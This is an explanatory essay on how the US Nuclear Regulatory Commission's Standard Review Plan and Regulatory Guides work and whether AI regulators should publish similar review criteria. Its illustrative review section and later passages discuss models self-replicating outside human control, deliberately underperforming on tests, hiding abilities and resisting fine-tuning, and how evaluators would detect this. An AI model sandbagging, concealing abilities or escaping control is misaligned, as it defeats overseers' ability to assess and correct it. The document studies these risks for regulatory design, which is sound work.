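# The NRC's Standard Review Plan and Regulatory Guides as a Model for AI Regulators

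## How the NRC's Standard Review Plan and Regulatory Guides work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear power plants in the United States. Before a company may build or run a reactor, the NRC's staff must find that the plant is safe enough. Their main set of published instructions is the Standard Review Plan (SRP, NUREG-0800), which describes what to check in a reactor application, how to check it, and which criteria to apply. The NRC also publishes Regulatory Guides. Each describes a method that the staff accept for meeting a regulation, though an applicant may choose another method and justify it.

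Both kinds of document bear on how officials should decide whether a complex and dangerous technology is safe enough, and whether they should publish how they decide. Governments now face these questions with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Publishing the criteria lets developers know in advance what officials will look for, and lets outsiders see whether officials did look for it. It also commits a regulator, to some degree, to what it knew when it wrote the criteria. For reactors, that degree depends on each document's legal standing and on how freely the staff can change their minds afterwards.

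### Statute, regulation and guidance

Congress set the broad standard in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, chiefly that a plant must give adequate protection to public health and safety. The Act leaves much open. For example, it requires the agency to grant a construction permit when an application is acceptable, but it does not define "construction", as the NRC noted in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, its July 2026 proposal to rewrite its reactor rules.

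The NRC's regulations, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), rank below the Act and bind applicants. Under Part 50, the older licensing route, a company gets a construction permit and then applies for an operating license while it builds. Part 52, added in 1989, offers a combined license that covers both steps. It also offers design certification, in which the NRC approves a standard design once, by rule, and later applicants refer to it. Some regulations set numerical limits on temperature, pressure or radiation dose, while others state little more than an aim. For example, Criterion 21 of the General Design Criteria, a list of basic design rules in an appendix to Part 50, requires among other things that the systems that shut down a reactor when something goes wrong have high functional reliability, in keeping with the functions they perform. It does not specify a figure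 for that reliability or a method of demonstrating it for a system that runs on software.

Regulatory Guides and the SRP fill that gap. The NRC writes the guides for applicants and the SRP for its own reviewers, and it designed the two to fit together. Regulatory Guide 1.70 lays out a standard format for the safety analysis report, in which an applicant describes the plant and argues that the company can build and run it safely. The SRP's sections use the same numbers as that format, so a reviewer reading section 10.4.4 of an application turns to section 10.4.4 of the SRP.

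The safety analysis report resembles what other industries call a safety case, but the regulator prescribes much more of its contents. An applicant under Part 50 files a preliminary version for the construction permit and a final version for the operating license. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, made the preliminary report compulsory in 1968. According to the NRC, the commission wanted to reduce the "time-consuming exchanges" in which its staff sought missing information. NRC staff respond to the applicant's report with a safety evaluation report, a published account of their review and findings. It records what they emphasized, what remains unresolved, where the plant departs from the SRP's criteria, and why they accepted the departure.

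### Origins and purpose of the SRP

The NRC first issued the SRP in 1975, as NUREG-75/087. The staff drew it from many years of setting safety requirements and applying them to real designs, according to the introduction to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2018), a draft third revision. The August 1975 office letter that made the SRP a routine tool called it "the integrated result of the hundreds of conscious choices" that staff and industry had already made. The SRP was written after the practice it records, which matters for anyone considering copying it for a younger technology.

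In July 1981, two years after part of a reactor core melted in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC reissued the handbook as NUREG-0800. The staff added positions prompted by the accident, identified more fully which requirements applied to each topic, and described in more detail how a reviewer decides whether an applicant has met them.

The NRC has since revised the SRP piecemeal. A program begun in 1991 produced a complete new draft in 1996. The NRC never approved it as a final revision, but staff used parts of it, including new sections on subjects that no other guidance covered. A January 2003 list of sections, the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, includes texts from July 1981 alongside drafts from April 1996 and December 2002. In 2005 the Commission ordered an update because it expected a new generation of applications, and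 the staff finished it in 2007. After the NRC issued four combined licenses in 2012, an internal review of lessons learned recommended updating the SRP every year. By the 2018 draft, the NRC instead planned a ten-year update cycle, revising individual sections as needed. Additions since 2007 include guidance on reviewing cyber security programs and a plant's capacity to withstand an aircraft impact.

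The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* (2005), the online version of the 1981 edition and its later changes, contains 234 files, with sections ranging from two to 33 pages. The agency also came to use the format beyond power reactors. The NRC's *Standard Review Plans and Associated Review Standards* lists similar plans for fuel factories, storage casks for spent fuel, license renewals and the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain.

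The SRP's stated purpose has hardly changed. It is to assure "the quality and uniformity of staff safety reviews", so two companies with the same design should get the same answer, whoever reviews it. Its second stated purpose is to let industry and the public see how the staff work. The NRC acknowledges that uniformity has limits. Before a review starts, the reviewer and a branch chief settle its scope and depth. They may examine a feature less closely if it matches one the staff have already reviewed, or more closely if recent operating experience raises concerns. They also have to adapt the text for anything other than the large light-water reactors (cooled by ordinary water) for which the staff wrote it. The SRP therefore standardizes the questions and criteria much more than the amount of scrutiny.

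### What a section contains

Every section follows the same order. The draft introduction to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1996) sets out six parts:

- **Areas of review:** the systems, analyses and data that the reviewer examines, and the help that other branches of the staff must give.
- **Acceptance criteria:** the regulations that apply, and the specific conditions under which the reviewer finds this part of the application adequate. A technical rationale explains why each regulation matters for this part of the plant.
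- **Review procedures:** the steps of the review, in order.
- **Evaluation findings:** a model of the conclusion that the reviewer should be able to reach and publish.
- **Implementation:** how the staff plan to use the section, and for which applications.
- **References:** the regulations, guides and standards on which the section relies.

The 2018 introduction keeps this scheme but gives the responsible office and the section's connections with other sections their own headings. The 1996 draft placed both under areas of review.

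Most of the substance is in the acceptance criteria. The NRC explains that the specific criteria typically record solutions its staff have accepted before for a given safety problem, so that reviewers take the same position when the problem returns. Often a criterion simply refers to a Regulatory Guide, an industry code or a "branch technical position", a short staff paper on a single design question.

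### A worked example: the turbine bypass system

The section on the turbine bypass system is short enough to follow from beginning to end. In a nuclear plant, steam drives a turbine that generates electricity. If demand drops suddenly, the turbine takes less steam, and the bypass sends a stated share of the flow straight to the condenser, where it turns back into water. The plant can then adjust to the drop without an automatic shutdown of the reactor or turbine. Operators also use the bypass to control pressure during startup and shutdown. The plant does not need the bypass in an emergency, because relief and safety valves keep the pressure down.

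The reviewer receives the matching section of the safety analysis report, which includes a description of the system, diagrams of its piping and instruments, and an evaluation of its capacity. The NRC's *Turbine Bypass System* (2007) covers the system from the point where it branches off the main steam line to the condenser. The reviewer considers whether operators can isolate a leaking part and can test and inspect the system in service, and whether a fault in the controls could open the bypass and disturb the reactor. Eight cross-references direct the reviewer to other sections of the SRP for related matters, such as fire protection and cracks in piping.

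Two General Design Criteria supply the main acceptance criteria. Criterion 4 covers the conditions that important equipment must withstand. An applicant meets it here by showing that a broken pipe or a malfunction in the bypass would not harm the equipment that shuts the plant down safely or that prevents or limits an accident. Criterion 34 covers the removal of heat that a reactor core keeps producing after shutdown, and the applicant meets it by showing that operators can use the bypass to shut the plant down in normal operation. The NRC does not class the bypass as important to safety, so the technical rationale gives two reasons for applying these criteria to it. Its failure could damage something that is important to safety, and its use reduces the demands on the safety systems.

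Another criterion covers certain boiling water reactors, where the bypass lines may help trap radioactive material after an accident. The applicant may build part of those lines to less than the highest earthquake classification if it has analyzed their strength under the design earthquake, applies the NRC's quality assurance rules and provides reliable power for the valves.

In the procedures, which come next, the reviewer checks that the diagrams show the whole system and that the applicant has given the important figures, including the largest sudden change in electrical load that the plant can absorb. Then, using engineering judgment and an analysis of how each component might fail, the reviewer determines that losing the bypass would not stop any essential system from working. On this last point, a matter of low risk, the NRC allows the reviewer to accept the applicant's confirming statements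 in the safety analysis report.

A Standard Review Plan section ends with a model finding for the reviewer to use. It states that the applicant has met each criterion and concludes that the design conforms to the applicable criteria, staff positions and industry standards "and is therefore acceptable". Before the text goes into the safety evaluation report, the reviewer has to verify that the evidence supports such a conclusion and state the basis for it. A model finding makes reports easy to compare across plants, but it also makes it easy to write the expected conclusion without enough evidence. The requirement to state a basis is the main protection against that.

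The staff do not specify in this section how much steam the bypass must carry. The applicant chooses a percentage and shows that it fits the rest of the design, and the criteria deal mostly with what happens if the system fails. The section is closer to a list of things the applicant must demonstrate than to the table of numerical pass marks that people sometimes picture when they argue over "fixed criteria". An engineer judges whether the applicant's demonstration succeeds.

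### How a Regulatory Guide adopts an industry standard

Regulatory Guide 1.152, on computers in safety systems, shows how the NRC applies broad regulations to a changing technology. The binding rules behind the guide are old and general, and were not written with modern software in mind. The introduction to the guide's first revision, *Criteria for Digital Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (1996), cites Criterion 21, which requires high functional reliability, and a rule on design control from the NRC's quality assurance criteria.

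To give them content, the staff turned to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards. Its standard 7-4.3.2 (IEEE, 2016) covers any device that relies on software instructions or programmable logic, from a computer to a component with firmware. It adds requirements for such devices to those in IEEE 603, a more general standard on nuclear safety systems.

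The staff endorse the standard in the guide, with exceptions and clarifications. An applicant who follows the standard with these qualifications can expect the staff to accept the approach. If the applicant ignores any of them, it has to argue those points separately. This lets the NRC use detailed work by outside engineers while still deciding for itself what is safe enough.

The NRC issued the fourth and latest revision, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), in July 2023. The guide's title has changed with the technology, from "digital computers" in 1996 to "use of computers" in a later revision and now "programmable digital devices", which includes hardware few people would call a computer. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts who advise the Commission independently of its staff, reviewed *Proposed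 Draft Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4* in late 2022, and the NRC published the draft for public comment in March 2023. These last steps were fairly quick, but the guide came out seven years after the edition of the standard it endorses.

The NRC can also make a standard part of a regulation. An applicant must then meet the standard or get the agency's permission to do otherwise, whereas a standard in a guide describes only one acceptable method. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, would add the 2018 edition of the general standard to Part 50.

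### Guidance that applicants may refuse but must answer

Neither the SRP nor a Regulatory Guide binds an applicant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the SRP does not replace the regulations, and applicants need not comply with it. However, a rule the Commission approved in March 1982, now 10 CFR 50.34(h), requires a company applying to build or operate a light-water plant to evaluate its design against the SRP, identify and describe every difference from the acceptance criteria, and discuss how each alternative provides an acceptable way of complying with the underlying regulation. These differences include methods of analysis and procedures as well as hardware.

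Part 52 imposes similar duties on applicants for early site permits, design certifications, combined licenses, standard design approvals and manufacturing licenses. Applicants for design certifications must compare their designs with the SRP revision in effect six months before the docket date, when the NRC formally accepts the application for review. They do not have to redo the comparison if staff publish a new revision during the review.

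In practice, applicants have more reason to follow the criteria than the criteria's legal status suggests. In the 1996 draft introduction, the NRC warned that applicants who propose other solutions "must expect longer review times and more extensive questioning". The staff reasoned that they had spent substantial time developing the existing criteria, and that a new approach might take as much effort again. They offered to consider novel proposals separately from any one license application, so that the extra review would not hold up one particular project. A company paying interest on a multibillion-dollar plant may choose the NRC's published method to avoid a year of extra questions, even when another method is as safe or safer.

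The wording also sometimes blurs the line between guidance and requirement. On the first page of the turbine bypass section, the NRC states that compliance with the SRP is not required. Six pages later, under implementation, it states that applicants for operating and combined licenses "will be required to comply with the provisions of this revision". The second passage most likely specifies which revision applies and still allows an applicant to propose an alternative, since the same part of the section provides for one, but a newcomer could reasonably read it as an order.

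The staff have less freedom than applicants. The NRC commits its reviewers to using the method in the section unless the applicant proposes an acceptable alternative. A reviewer who wants to demand more than the criteria require has to explain why this plant is different or persuade the agency to change the criteria.

### Changing position after approval

Once the NRC has approved a plant, the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, also limits the changes it can require. The rule defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that results from a new or amended regulation, or from a staff position that is new or different from the previous one. To impose a backfit, the agency must normally show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the cost. The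 agency need not show this when the change is necessary to bring the plant into compliance with its license or existing rules, or to ensure adequate protection of the public.

The reference to staff positions ties this rule to the SRP. If the staff approve a plant because it meets an SRP criterion and later come to think the criterion is too weak, they can tighten the text for future applicants fairly easily. But applying the new text to the existing plant is a backfit, which they must justify. As a small example, the NRC exempts plants that received their operating licenses before April 1984 from the 2007 revision of the turbine bypass section.

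Certified designs have similar protection. When a company's application for a combined license refers to a certified design, the staff do not review the certified part again, and the Commission may change it only on one of the seven grounds currently listed in the regulations. One ground is that the change would make plants of the same design more alike, and the NRC's July 2026 proposal would remove it.

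These limits protect owners, because reactors would be hard to finance if the staff could reopen a design whenever their views changed. But they also make it hard for the regulator to take back a criterion it accepted too early. If a flaw in the criterion threatens adequate protection, the agency can act regardless of expense. If the flaw only leaves plants somewhat less safe than they could be, the agency has to show that the improvement is worth the money, either for each plant or for a whole class of plants.

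## The case for written review guidance in AI regulation

Some researchers and advocacy groups think an AI regulator should limit its own freedom by publishing its review criteria, as the NRC has done, largely because US officials now make decisions about frontier models without published criteria. No published proposal appears to name the SRP as a model for an AI regulator. A few draw on the NRC or its British counterpart, and others recommend similar practices based on banking, accounting and securities regulation.

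### How US officials decide now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's office for evaluating frontier models. Developers submit models to it voluntarily, and its budget is $15 million. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes a decision that bypassed this process. On June 12, 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. By Sexton's account, another company had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had changed to make the model safe.

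Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and drew a very different response. He asks whether officials would have issued the same order after a similar call about that model. Without a stated criterion, outsiders cannot tell. Review guidance would have given Anthropic a standard to argue from and everyone else a way to check whether the government treated the two companies alike. Guidance alone would not have prevented the directive, because the officials were using export powers rather than completing a review.

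*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the broader complaint that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The blueprint does not list these releases.

### What written guidance is meant to achieve

Supporters of written review guidance want regulators to treat similar cases alike. Sexton argues that an approach to frontier safety that "lacks predictability and equal treatment will fail", because arbitrary decisions slow innovation and weaken public trust, and politicized ones may let more dangerous models through. The NRC gives its reviewers common criteria for much the same reason.

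Developers would also know what evidence to prepare, some of which is much easier to collect during a model's development than after a reviewer asks for it. Missing information delayed early reactor reviews. Similar delays would set an AI developer back proportionately more, because a reactor takes years to build, whereas frontier models, as Sexton notes, come out on a timescale of months.

If the regulator publishes its findings as well as its criteria, outsiders can check whether a reviewer skipped a criterion or accepted weak evidence on it. They can also object to a criterion before anyone relies on it, which is harder when the criterion is only an unwritten habit in a small office.

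Written guidance also preserves knowledge when people leave. Sexton wants a system "durable enough to outlast any single administration". ARI would require the government to rotate its examination teams to keep them independent of the companies they examine. Each new team would need a record of what its predecessors had accepted and why. The SRP began as such a record, but it drew on many years of reactor reviews, and an AI regulator does not yet have comparable experience.

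### What the proposals take from nuclear regulation

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed proposal for published guidelines. It proposes that developers justify a deployment with a safety case, and suggests how regulators should judge one. Regulators would begin with "soft guidelines" that describe what evidence is sufficient. This would help them prepare for the first cases and let outside experts help work out the standards. The paper's model for these guidelines is the Safety Assessment Principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It cites the NRC on a different point, the need to renew certifications.

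Clymer and colleagues would then turn the guidelines into hard standards wherever possible, because a holistic judgment of a safety case may not be objective. They compare this to an aviation standard that requires an aircraft's navigation system to estimate its position to within ten nautical miles, at a specified reliability.

They also want each hard standard to come with the argument for it. Their example is a commitment by Anthropic to take specific measures to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if its systems can survive and replicate on the internet. The argument is that a system is probably safe if it cannot replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions on the server well enough. Writing the argument down lets people see when the standard stops making sense, for example because the monitoring no longer works.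 The technical rationale in an SRP section serves a similar purpose.

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, a TIME essay that names the NRC, software safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf (2023) criticizes AI companies for comparing their technology to nuclear power while resisting rules for their existing products. She argues that nuclear regulators assess every component of a plant, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a catastrophe. She says that methods for assessing hardware, software and data already exist, and that AI companies could adopt them immediately for high-risk uses.

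However, Khlaaf opposes a general license to build AI. She argues that AI systems have no unique software components, so a regulator could not license them without heavily restricting other computing, and that a license would reserve basic technology for a privileged few. Her essay supports technical criteria like those in Regulatory Guide 1.152, which covers computers in reactor safety systems. It is less useful to a regulator worried about what a whole model can do, because a trained model can have a dangerous capability even if its components are sound.

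The NRC is also one of the cases in a study for the research organization RAND. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven US compliance regimes, in fields that also included chemicals, electricity and health care. Their subject is security, meaning the protection of models from theft and tampering, and not the review of a model's safety. They found several useful practices at the NRC:

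- It publishes proposed rules and technical guidance for comment.
- It estimates the costs and benefits of actions that would affect the companies it licenses.
- It requires those companies to report performance indicators and security events, and directs inspections toward recurring or serious problems.
- It posts enforcement actions on its website, and can modify, suspend or revoke a license.

The study gives qualified support to detailed written criteria. One security manager told the researchers that prescriptive rules for handling classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little room for doubt. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid. Mitch and colleagues conclude that no single type of requirement is best, and they had too little public data on security performance to tell which regimes work best. Their evidence therefore shows that written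 criteria are workable and that some companies like them, but it does not show that the criteria improve security.

### The EU's code as a kind of Regulatory Guide

The European Union already has a document that works much like a Regulatory Guide. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes in much more detail how a developer can meet these broad duties.

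Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act until European technical standards are available. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets them. In guidelines issued the same month, the Commission suggested that such a developer could compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that developers that do not sign might face more requests for information and for access to their models.

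This closely resembles the position of a reactor company that departs from the SRP, which must explain each difference and expect more questions. But a reactor company can follow the NRC's guidance on one topic and argue for its own method on the next, whereas a developer must sign the code by the chapter. The NRC must also approve a plant, while the Commission does not have to approve a model before its release. The code is addressed to developers and does not tell the Commission's staff, step by step, how to judge the evidence developers submit. The EU therefore has a counterpart to the Regulatory Guides, but not to the SRP.

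### Who would use such guidance in the United States

Several US proposals would create reviewers who need written guidance. The most developed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues on July 23. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would assess whether a developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like "adequate protection" in the Atomic Energy Act, the definition leaves most practical questions open.

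A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for the assessments, through a process that includes public comment. But each IVO would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods in a plan submitted with its license application, and the bill's rulemaking section does not require anyone to publish that plan. Two licensed IVOs could therefore use different methods on similar models and reach different conclusions. The SRP was meant to solve this problem among the NRC's own staff. The Under Secretary would also have to find every part of each plan adequate, and would need criteria for doing so.

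The bill's supporters regard this flexibility as a strength. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing expert organizations "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". The NRC takes a middle course by putting most of its technical detail in guidance that applicants may depart from with good reason. The Under Secretary could publish similar nonbinding guidance for IVOs.

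The bill would also address part of Sexton's complaint about Fable 5. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to rescind the order once the developer met those conditions.

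The FRONTIER Act grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, which the same two sponsors released as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would publish their own safety frameworks, and CAISI's director would license the IVOs that audit and assess them. Sexton points out that neither proposal requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Reviewers would mostly judge a company's safety practices and would not approve each model the way the NRC approves each plant.

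ARI's blueprint goes furthest on published criteria. The government would set and periodically review binding minimum standards for every developer's safety framework. Its examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. ARI would eventually let licensed private verifiers help with the first check, but would always reserve the second for the government.

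The blueprint is modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks, the oversight board for company auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's reporting rules. It still resembles nuclear practice, but differs in two important ways. Developers could not depart from the minimum standards by justifying an alternative, as applicants can with the SRP. Revisions could change the technical details but could not lower the margin of safety set in the previous cycle.

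### An illustrative section for an AI reviewer

The following example was written for this reference, and no regulator has adopted it. It applies the format of an SRP section to one kind of safety argument, that a model is too weak to cause a particular catastrophe even without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument and break it into five subclaims, which the example uses for its acceptance criteria. They consider such arguments practical and potentially strong, but expect them to fail as models improve. A regulator would therefore need other sections for models that have dangerous capabilities and whose safety depends on safeguards.

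**Areas of review.** The developer claims that its model could not sustain itself on the internet outside human control. To do so, the model would have to obtain computing power, copy itself onto it and earn enough money to keep running. The reviewer examines the developer's list of ways this might happen, its tests and its plans to monitor the model after release. A separate section covers the security of the model's weights.

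**Acceptance criteria.** The developer shows that:

1. **The test tasks represent the danger.** Every plausible route to the catastrophe depends on at least one task in the test set, so a model that fails the tasks could not complete the route. Safe substitutes are necessary because testing the real thing could cause the harm.
2. **The model fails the tasks after further training.** The developer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of people completing the tasks. Ordinary prompting is not enough, because a model may have abilities that it does not readily show, or may deliberately perform badly.
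3. **The further training would have revealed the ability.** The examples are numerous and varied, the training worked as intended, and the developer has considered whether the model could succeed by a method that the examples do not show, or could resist the training.
4. **The model will remain incapable while in use.** The developer accounts for anything the model may learn after release and for modifications by users. If it plans to release the weights, it cannot rely on being able to withdraw the model later.
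5. **The testers are good enough.** They are sufficiently competitive with the people who might misuse the model, and with the model itself, at finding routes to the catastrophe. Because they will miss some, the model must fail by a comfortable margin, which the developer measures with easier versions of the tasks.

The third criterion would be the hardest to write well. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the assumptions behind this use of fine-tuning. The NRC's criteria usually record solutions its staff have already accepted, but for this one an AI regulator would have to describe an unsolved research problem and ask developers for their best answer.

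**Review procedures.** The reviewer compares the developer's list of routes with an independent one, traces each route to a test task, and repeats a sample of the tests, including the fine-tuning. To check the third criterion, the reviewer asks the developer to train a copy of the model to hide a harmless ability, then checks whether the same fine-tuning restores it. An outside team writes the strongest case that the model is dangerous, which Clymer and colleagues call a "risk case", and the reviewer answers it in the published report.

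**Evaluation finding.** If the evidence supports it, the reviewer signs a finding like this one, in which the details are invented:

> The developer identified nine routes by which the model might sustain itself outside human control. We searched independently and found one more, which the developer then tested. Each route depends on at least one of 14 tasks. After fine-tuning on human demonstrations, the model completed none of them, and only two of the easier versions. The same fine-tuning recovered an ability that the developer had hidden in a test copy. This does not prove that it would recover every hidden ability, so we rely on the margin of safety to cover the remaining doubt. We answer the outside team's risk case in an appendix. We find that the developer has met the five acceptance criteria for using the model on its own servers for six months after release. This finding does not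 cover releasing the weights. The developer must seek a new review if it modifies the model substantially, or if monitoring shows that the model can complete any of the 14 tasks.

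## The case against fixed criteria for reviewing AI models

A regulator that adopted a section like the example above would decide in advance what a developer must show and with what evidence. Some researchers who want strong oversight of frontier models think this is the wrong place to start. They doubt that a regulator knows enough to write good criteria, or that anyone can yet measure what the criteria describe. Others think lessons from nuclear engineering are of little use for a system that might work against its assessors.

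### Letting developers make their own argument

Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the outcome, and the developer chooses how to reach it and defends that choice, usually in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with specific rules. According to the paper, a safety case has to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a collection of test results or a list of good practices the developer followed does not make that argument. The paper's sketch of a safety case sets the objective of keeping the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year.

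Energy, petrochemical and transport companies once demonstrated safety mainly by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not push companies to assess their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. Fixed criteria for AI models could have the same weakness, since a developer might pass every test on a regulator's list without asking what the list leaves out.

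Buhl and colleagues see other advantages in safety cases. A regulator may be unable to specify adequate practices, and whatever it does specify may soon be out of date and hard to change. The NRC's backfit rule, for example, makes it hard to impose a stricter criterion on plants already approved. Rules also give developers little reason to invent better practices. With a safety case, the developer has to find good practices, and it usually has more information, money and expertise than the regulator.

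But outsiders can check compliance with a short public rule more easily than with a long, technical and partly secret argument. Officials can also apply a rule more consistently, and companies often find it cheaper to satisfy. Other comparisons could favor either approach. Companies can exploit loopholes in rules, but a subjective review may let a weak safety case through. Industry may find it easier to lobby over the text of a rule, but a reviewer with wide discretion has more room to favor one company or to give in to a minister who wants a model approved.

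They conclude that the choice depends on the industry. Safety cases suit an industry where experts cannot say which precise measures work, rules are slow to change, developers know far more than the regulator, and the product is dangerous enough to justify an expensive review. It also helps if the companies are few and rich. Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI mostly fits this description, but note that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that have used them for decades, although most practitioners believe they do.

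Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reach a similar position. They place requirements on a spectrum from broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, to specific rules, such as an order to evaluate models under a named protocol. They recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The balance would then shift toward rules.

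Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions. They assume that nobody understands the risks well, that the risks change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They think developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators, despite limited expertise and information, can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They accept that if some of these assumptions are wrong, a regulator might do better with more rules.

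The two assumptions about regulators are in tension, because an office that lacks the expertise to write a good rule may also miss the flaw in a long technical argument from a company that wants to release its product. CAISI, with its small budget, would be in that position. Published criteria would at least give its reviewers a list of questions that the company did not choose.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, and perhaps on which standard arguments they find acceptable. They say regulators may want to delay using safety cases until they can tell developers more clearly what they expect. They cite the NRC and its British counterpart as examples of regulators that use safety cases to judge compliance. Since applicants may depart from the SRP's criteria and justify the alternative, the disagreement is mostly about how specific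 the guidance should be.

It could also become more specific over time. Buhl and colleagues propose that regulators learn from safety cases which practices work, then turn those practices into rules for later models of similar capability. NRC staff built the SRP in much the same way, from solutions they had already accepted. In AI, however, the rules would always lag behind the most capable models, so the models that worry people most would still be judged on argument alone.

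### The British alternative to the SRP

The Safety Assessment Principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which Clymer and colleagues took as their model, are an example of less specific review guidance. Like the SRP, they are published guidance that a nuclear regulator wrote for its own staff. But a British nuclear company organizes its safety case as it sees fit and chooses its own methods. The inspector selects the relevant principles and judges the safety case against them. Unlike an American applicant, the company has no legal duty to identify and explain every departure from the guidance.

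A reviewer using the SRP accepts a design if it conforms to the criteria. In Britain, a plant that satisfies a principle may still need improvement, because the law requires a company to reduce risk unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The ONR supports this judgment with pairs of numerical targets. For the risk of accidents at a site killing 100 or more people, the upper target is one in 100,000 per year and the lower is one in ten million. The ONR expects a new plant at least to meet the upper target. Below the lower target, inspectors need not press for further reductions, though the company's legal duty remains.

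The difference in style is visible in the guidance on software. In Regulatory Guide 1.152, the NRC endorses a particular engineering standard, with exceptions. Under the British principles, a safety system that depends heavily on software should be supported by two kinds of evidence, one showing that the developers followed excellent practice throughout and the other showing that separate checks of the finished product give confidence in it. This approach could suit AI models, which nobody can test exhaustively.

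The drawback of the British style is that it relies more on the inspector's judgment. Two inspectors may weigh the same evidence differently, and a new AI regulator would have few people with enough experience to weigh it at all. The regulator might therefore write its guidance in the British style where the science is unsettled, for instance on whether a model is hiding an ability, and in more detail where good practice is already clear, such as how to report a test.

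### Criteria without reliable tests

A regulator may know what developers should show but have no reliable way to check it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raised this problem in July 2026 in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

They were responding to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US standards body for frontier AI. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first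 and later required for deployment in the United States.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that no settled science exists for assessing AI models. Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them. Evaluators do not report the uncertainty in their results. A certificate also stops being valid if the system changes before it is next tested.

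Saturation only partly undermines the example section, which requires the developer to show that its model fails a set of dangerous tasks. If the model starts completing them all, the test is still useful, because the developer can no longer claim that the model is too weak to cause harm. But the regulator can no longer use the test to tell how much more dangerous the next model is.

Unreported uncertainty is a more serious problem. In the invented finding, the model completed none of 14 tasks. If these were independent attempts at equally difficult tasks, the result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 19 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To bring that limit below 1 percent, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. A regulator can partly address this by stating in the criterion how many attempts it expects and how the developer should report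 the uncertainty, but more attempts would not help if the tasks were the wrong ones.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case partly addresses the problem of models that change. The developer leaves a buffer for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and supporting software, and for a stated amount of further training. Once the model uses up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. The buffer is only as reliable as the developer's forecast of those improvements.

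Nguyen and colleagues would have the regulator certify a developer's processes and its arrangements for continuous monitoring, instead of a model's score on one benchmark on one day. They also want any standards body to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, and they want its charter to require it to revise its methods regularly.

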